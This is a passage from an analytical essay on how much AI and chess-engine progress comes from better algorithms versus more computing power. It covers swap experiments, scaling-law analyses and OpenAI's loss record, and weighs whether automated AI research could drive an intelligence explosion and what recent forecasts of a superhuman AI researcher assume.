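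Hippke estimates that software explains 50–70% of the progress, but the calculation looks wrong. Eight times more computing raised Stockfish 3 by 189 Elo points. The gap between the two versions is 379 points in an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate differences because the program only plays itself. Hippke divides 189 by each gap to get hardware's share, 50% or 30%. But if these ratings compare the versions on equal hardware, software accounts for the whole gap, and the hardware gain should be added to it. Hardware's share is then 189 out of 568 points, or 189 out of 820, which leaves 67–77% for software.

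All the games in this follow-up were played at 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumes that the result holds for longer ones. The follow-up also doesn't separate adaptation from improvement. Since version 12, Stockfish has judged positions with a small neural network that benefits from the vector instructions of modern processors. To find out how much of the factor of 32 is adaptation, someone would have to run the first match with the same two versions on a 2013 machine, cutting Stockfish 13's computing until Stockfish 3 caught up.

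Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a larger neural network, gives some idea of what such a match might show. Programs of this kind can outplay conventional ones on modern hardware. Hippke estimates that Leela would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium from the 1990s, but that Stockfish 8 would reach the same rating with half the computing. Leela's handicap on the Pentium is modest, since it would still play far above Kasparov's level. Larger networks may not run on such machines at all.

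One commenter on Christiano's post gave a more striking example from the game of Go. KataGo, running on a single processor core and looking at just one line of play per move, reaches a strong amateur level that older programs could not reach on large clusters. But nobody could plausibly have trained its network on the desktop computers of twenty years earlier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly raises the possibility that a few changes that help most at large scale account for much of the measured progress in language models.

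### Long-run records

Swap experiments cover few fields because old programs are hard to run. A wider view requires historical records of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) used such records for SAT solvers, board games, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, mixed-integer programming and machine learning. It found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much as hardware, which would make them a third to a half of the total improvement.

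The evidence varies widely by field. A summary of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reports that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, about half of that from hardware, though the estimates are very noisy. For factoring, Grace could not tell how much hardware had contributed. SAT solvers improved by only 5–15% a year in competitions, which compounds to between 2.7 and 16 times over twenty years, while surveys that chose their problems afterwards showed much faster progress. The physics simulations and mixed-integer programming were also singled out after software had sped them up, so the huge speedups for mixed-integer programming are probably a poor guide to software in general. The data also stop in 2013, and AI Impacts notes that machine learning in particular has moved faster since.

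Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give hardware a much larger role. They estimate that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Their estimate is 88% for chess, where a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, 49% for Go, and 87% for protein folding, though the last is based on only five data points.

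These percentages are the share of the variation in performance explained by a straight-line fit of performance against the logarithm of computing power. Because software and hardware both improved year after year, the percentages don't isolate hardware's contribution, as they would if software had stayed the same or changed at random. If each had doubled in efficiency every two years, the line would fit perfectly and all the improvement would be attributed to computing power.

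In Hippke's data, Stockfish 8 falls from a rating of about 3400 to 2850 as computing speed drops from about 100,000 MIPS to 68, which is 174 points for each factor of ten. Since the program stays the same, this is the effect of computing alone. Those 174 points are about 70% of the 242 that Thompson and colleagues found across the history of chess programs, so the rest of their figure may well come from software that improved at the same time. The comparison is loose because the effect of extra computing depends heavily on the starting speed. Hippke says that a doubling adds about 300 points at very low speeds and only about 30 after ten doublings.

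Thompson and colleagues know about the problem of shared trends, and argue that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing improves results. They are surely right, but this doesn't settle how much of the improvement came from computing power. In an appendix they compare changes in performance with changes in computing power, which removes the shared trend. For Go the relationship holds up fairly well, at 209 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. For chess the estimate drops to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and the relationship explains 3% of the variation instead of 88%. The test is noisy, and Thompson and colleagues point out that it is also strict, since designers may need time to take full advantage of new hardware.

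That delay is Christiano's adaptation again, and much of the disagreement arises because the methods classify it differently. Thompson and colleagues count it as hardware, and say that their figure implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". In the match between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, it counts as software. Hippke's simulated 486 mostly excludes it, since software gains nothing on a small machine from being adapted to large ones. Hippke's measure is the most relevant to Gwern's self-optimizing stack, where programs would improve while the chips stayed the same, because there would be no bigger computers to adapt to.

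## Efficiency gains in neural networks and the pace of AI progress

The self-optimizing stack in Gwern's footnote could gain speed by using chips better or by getting the same results with less arithmetic. Large neural networks leave little room for better use of chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta trained its largest model at 38–43% of the chips' peak rate, so full use of the chips would have made training about 2.5 times faster at most.

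Engineers can also raise the peak by storing numbers less precisely. On chips with suitable circuits, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the rate. But four halvings take a 16-bit number down to a single bit, and a model would probably stop learning properly well before that. Even with both limits reached, the same operations would run at most 40 times faster. Much of the effort also goes into restoring lost utilisation. Newer chips do arithmetic faster and larger clusters spend more time moving data, so utilisation falls until somebody rewrites the code, as Schardl found with his matrix program.

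*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case of AI improving the software used to train it. In this Google DeepMind system, the language model Gemini proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The system found a better way to divide up matrix multiplications in Gemini's own training. Those routines ran 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, they must have taken only about 5% of the training time, so even making them instantaneous would have saved only that much. On a run with 10,000 chips, a 1% saving is equivalent to 100 chips. That saves a lot of money but adds very little to the next round of AI improvement.

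### Algorithms that need scale

Estimates of past gains from better algorithms are far larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving roughly every nine months. At that rate, the entire remaining gain from better chip utilisation equals about a year of algorithmic progress.

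Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with some components replaced by older versions. Then they measured how much more computation each version needed to predict unseen text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. With all the changes together, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so individual speed-ups can badly overstate their combined effect.

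In experiments at several sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The gap grows in this way when the two designs improve at different rates as computation increases. Suppose the avoidable part of the prediction error falls as C^−a for the LSTM and C^−b for the Transformer, where C is the computation used in training. The LSTM then needs more computation than the Transformer by a factor proportional to C^(b/a − 1). If b were 20% larger than a, this factor would grow tenfold whenever C grew 100,000-fold, even if nobody improved either design.

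In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published advice on dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected it in 2022, recommending that both increase in the same proportion. This correction also saves more as budgets grow, because the old advice does little harm on small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a typical notable model of 2023, which took about 10^22 operations to train. They attribute a factor of 352 to the Transformer, 3.7 to Chinchilla (assuming that developers followed the two recipes) and 2.6 to everything else, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, used because the factors multiply, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times this total, and better data or many small innovations might explain the difference.

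The extrapolation spans some five orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI's essay on the subject called it heroic. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, but nobody has trained an LSTM at the extrapolated scale to check.

If the result holds, it weakens the idea that better algorithms could bring large gains on small or old machines. For a training run of 10^16 operations, which a modern AI chip completes in about half a minute, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms might bring only a factor of 20. Moore's law gives a factor of 32 over the same time. Someone with a small computer in 2012 would have gained less from the methods of 2023 than from waiting for better hardware. This is another case of the adaptation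 to bigger computers that Christiano described, which probably accounts for much more of the progress in language models than in chess.

It also makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline model. If developers keep training the same kind of Transformer on ever larger budgets, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays the same relative to an ordinary Transformer.

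Some evidence points the other way. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that the computation needed to match a famous 2012 image classifier fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. The target was fixed and small, so people with modest machines could benefit from this gain. Gundlach and colleagues also left out experiments on training data, where much of the gain may lie. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year. At 10^19 operations, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer methods 3.7-fold. They scored the models on fairly easy questions, mostly multiple-choice, which might favour text chosen for its educational value. The gain still suggests that a small computer can do much better with well-chosen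 data, although preparing that data may take a large computer.

### Whether AI research could feed itself

Suppose now that the number of chips stays fixed and AI systems do all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the total research done so far, and suppose that each doubling of R brings r doublings of A. The same chips can then run a number of AI researchers proportional to A, so research accumulates at a rate

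dR/dt = k·R^r

for some constant k. Each doubling of R takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows. If r is 1.2, each takes 13% less time, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about eight times the length of the first. Real growth would hit some ceiling first. (This r is not the exponent in Forethought's model described earlier. In that model's terms it is λ/β, so the condition for explosive growth is the same.)

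A common way to estimate r is to divide the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that r will be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI takes over the research, with a central value of 1.2. This range includes both progress that soon slows down and a very fast intelligence explosion.

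Scale-dependent algorithms lower the estimate, because the measurements of past progress come from a period when developers' budgets were growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only if there is enough training computation to use them. In that case, even brilliant new algorithms would soon stop helping if the number of chips stayed fixed.

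In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the direction of the argument but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare each year's algorithms with the previous year's rather than with an LSTM. In his hypothetical example, a company spends 10^25 operations on a model in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 on a better one in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. A fair test for a world with fixed computing power would run the new algorithms with 10^25 operations. If the old algorithms needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain would be 2.5-fold.

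This removes most of the distortion, but the rest could matter. Measured in doublings, 2.5 is about a quarter less than 3.3, and a correction of that size would lower r from 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson's conclusion is safe only if r is well above 1. He asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

The other difficulty is that AI researchers learn by running experiments, which need chips. If experiments took up half the time in a research project and nobody could speed them up, unlimited AI labour would only double the pace, by Amdahl's law. In practice, researchers can choose better experiments or run smaller ones, but it is unclear how much this can help. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied four AI companies' use of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. One version of their analysis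 implies that extra researchers can readily make up for a shortage of computing power. Another, which allows for the rising cost of experiments near the size of the leading models, implies that extra researchers can hardly make up for it.

Gundlach and colleagues' results give a reason to take the second version seriously. If the best new algorithms look unremarkable or even hurt performance at small scale, researchers with a fixed number of chips may have trouble recognising them.

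### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, contains the best recent data on whether progress is accelerating, a record of the company's pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece of text that came next. OpenAI measures this loss on its own code, which it keeps out of training. A summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

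In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to this record, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

Progress during the slow period was uneven, however. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, brought a fall of 0.08, about as much as the fitted line shows for the whole period up to 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that little then changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Some of this may be an artefact, because between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it cuts text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they were. Mowshowitz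 doubts that measurement explains the shape of the curve but notes that the test set is small.

Even a perfectly measured loss curve cannot show how much better the algorithms have become. In a simple scaling law,

L = E + K·(A·C)^−α

where L is the loss, E is a floor that no model can get below, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training computation, and K and α are constants. Only the product of A and C affects the loss, so ten times more computation lowers it exactly as much as algorithms ten times better. To separate them, one needs to know how much computation went into each model. Larger or better sets of training text complicate matters further.

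The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then trained larger models with computing power it already had. If that is right, the average over the whole record, roughly 0.06 a year, is a better guide to the underlying pace than the slope on either side of the bend. It would also mean that there was a hardware overhang inside OpenAI, and that using it up produced part of the acceleration.

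Loss also does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, gives this as a drawback of the measure. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that openly available reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improved 52% as fast as the best open models did overall (plausible range 35–75%). Progress can therefore be rapid even when the loss curve is flat. Conversely, capability indexes do not show the bend of 2026. According to Techkoll's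 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss does not measure.

One indication of what AI systems can already do for the stack is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

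That code is a large part of what a self-optimizing stack would have to rewrite. A 25% success rate is less of an obstacle if tests can reject the failures with little effort, since an agent can try again. AlphaEvolve worked this way, and Luu's agents did much better once they had a good benchmark. But a change to serving code can be fast on the benchmark and still give wrong answers or fail under real traffic, so checking it probably takes more human time than checking a single routine.

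### Forecasts

METR has also estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. This estimate was the main reason the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI has made progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%.

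All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean an AI so good that a company would prefer it alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028. The table shows the predicted dates for the superhuman researcher from several of their methods.

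| Method | Predicted date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

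The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods draw on a short period of unusually fast progress and the earliest date depends directly on METR's uncertain estimate. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the speed-up. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling in late 2025. Both companies may have had a one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. If so, the faster pace is weak evidence of a feedback loop.

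Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI is speeding up research and expects full automation sooner than he did before, but he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". He thinks a doubling of pace from extra AI labour rules out the view that a shortage of chips would block any large speed-up, though the shortage could still limit progress later.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that the wait would be much longer. One of his reasons was that AI progress had required growth in both computing power for experiments and the number of researchers, and past data could not show that either would be enough alone. If he is right, the loop could stall for lack of chips even if r is favourable.
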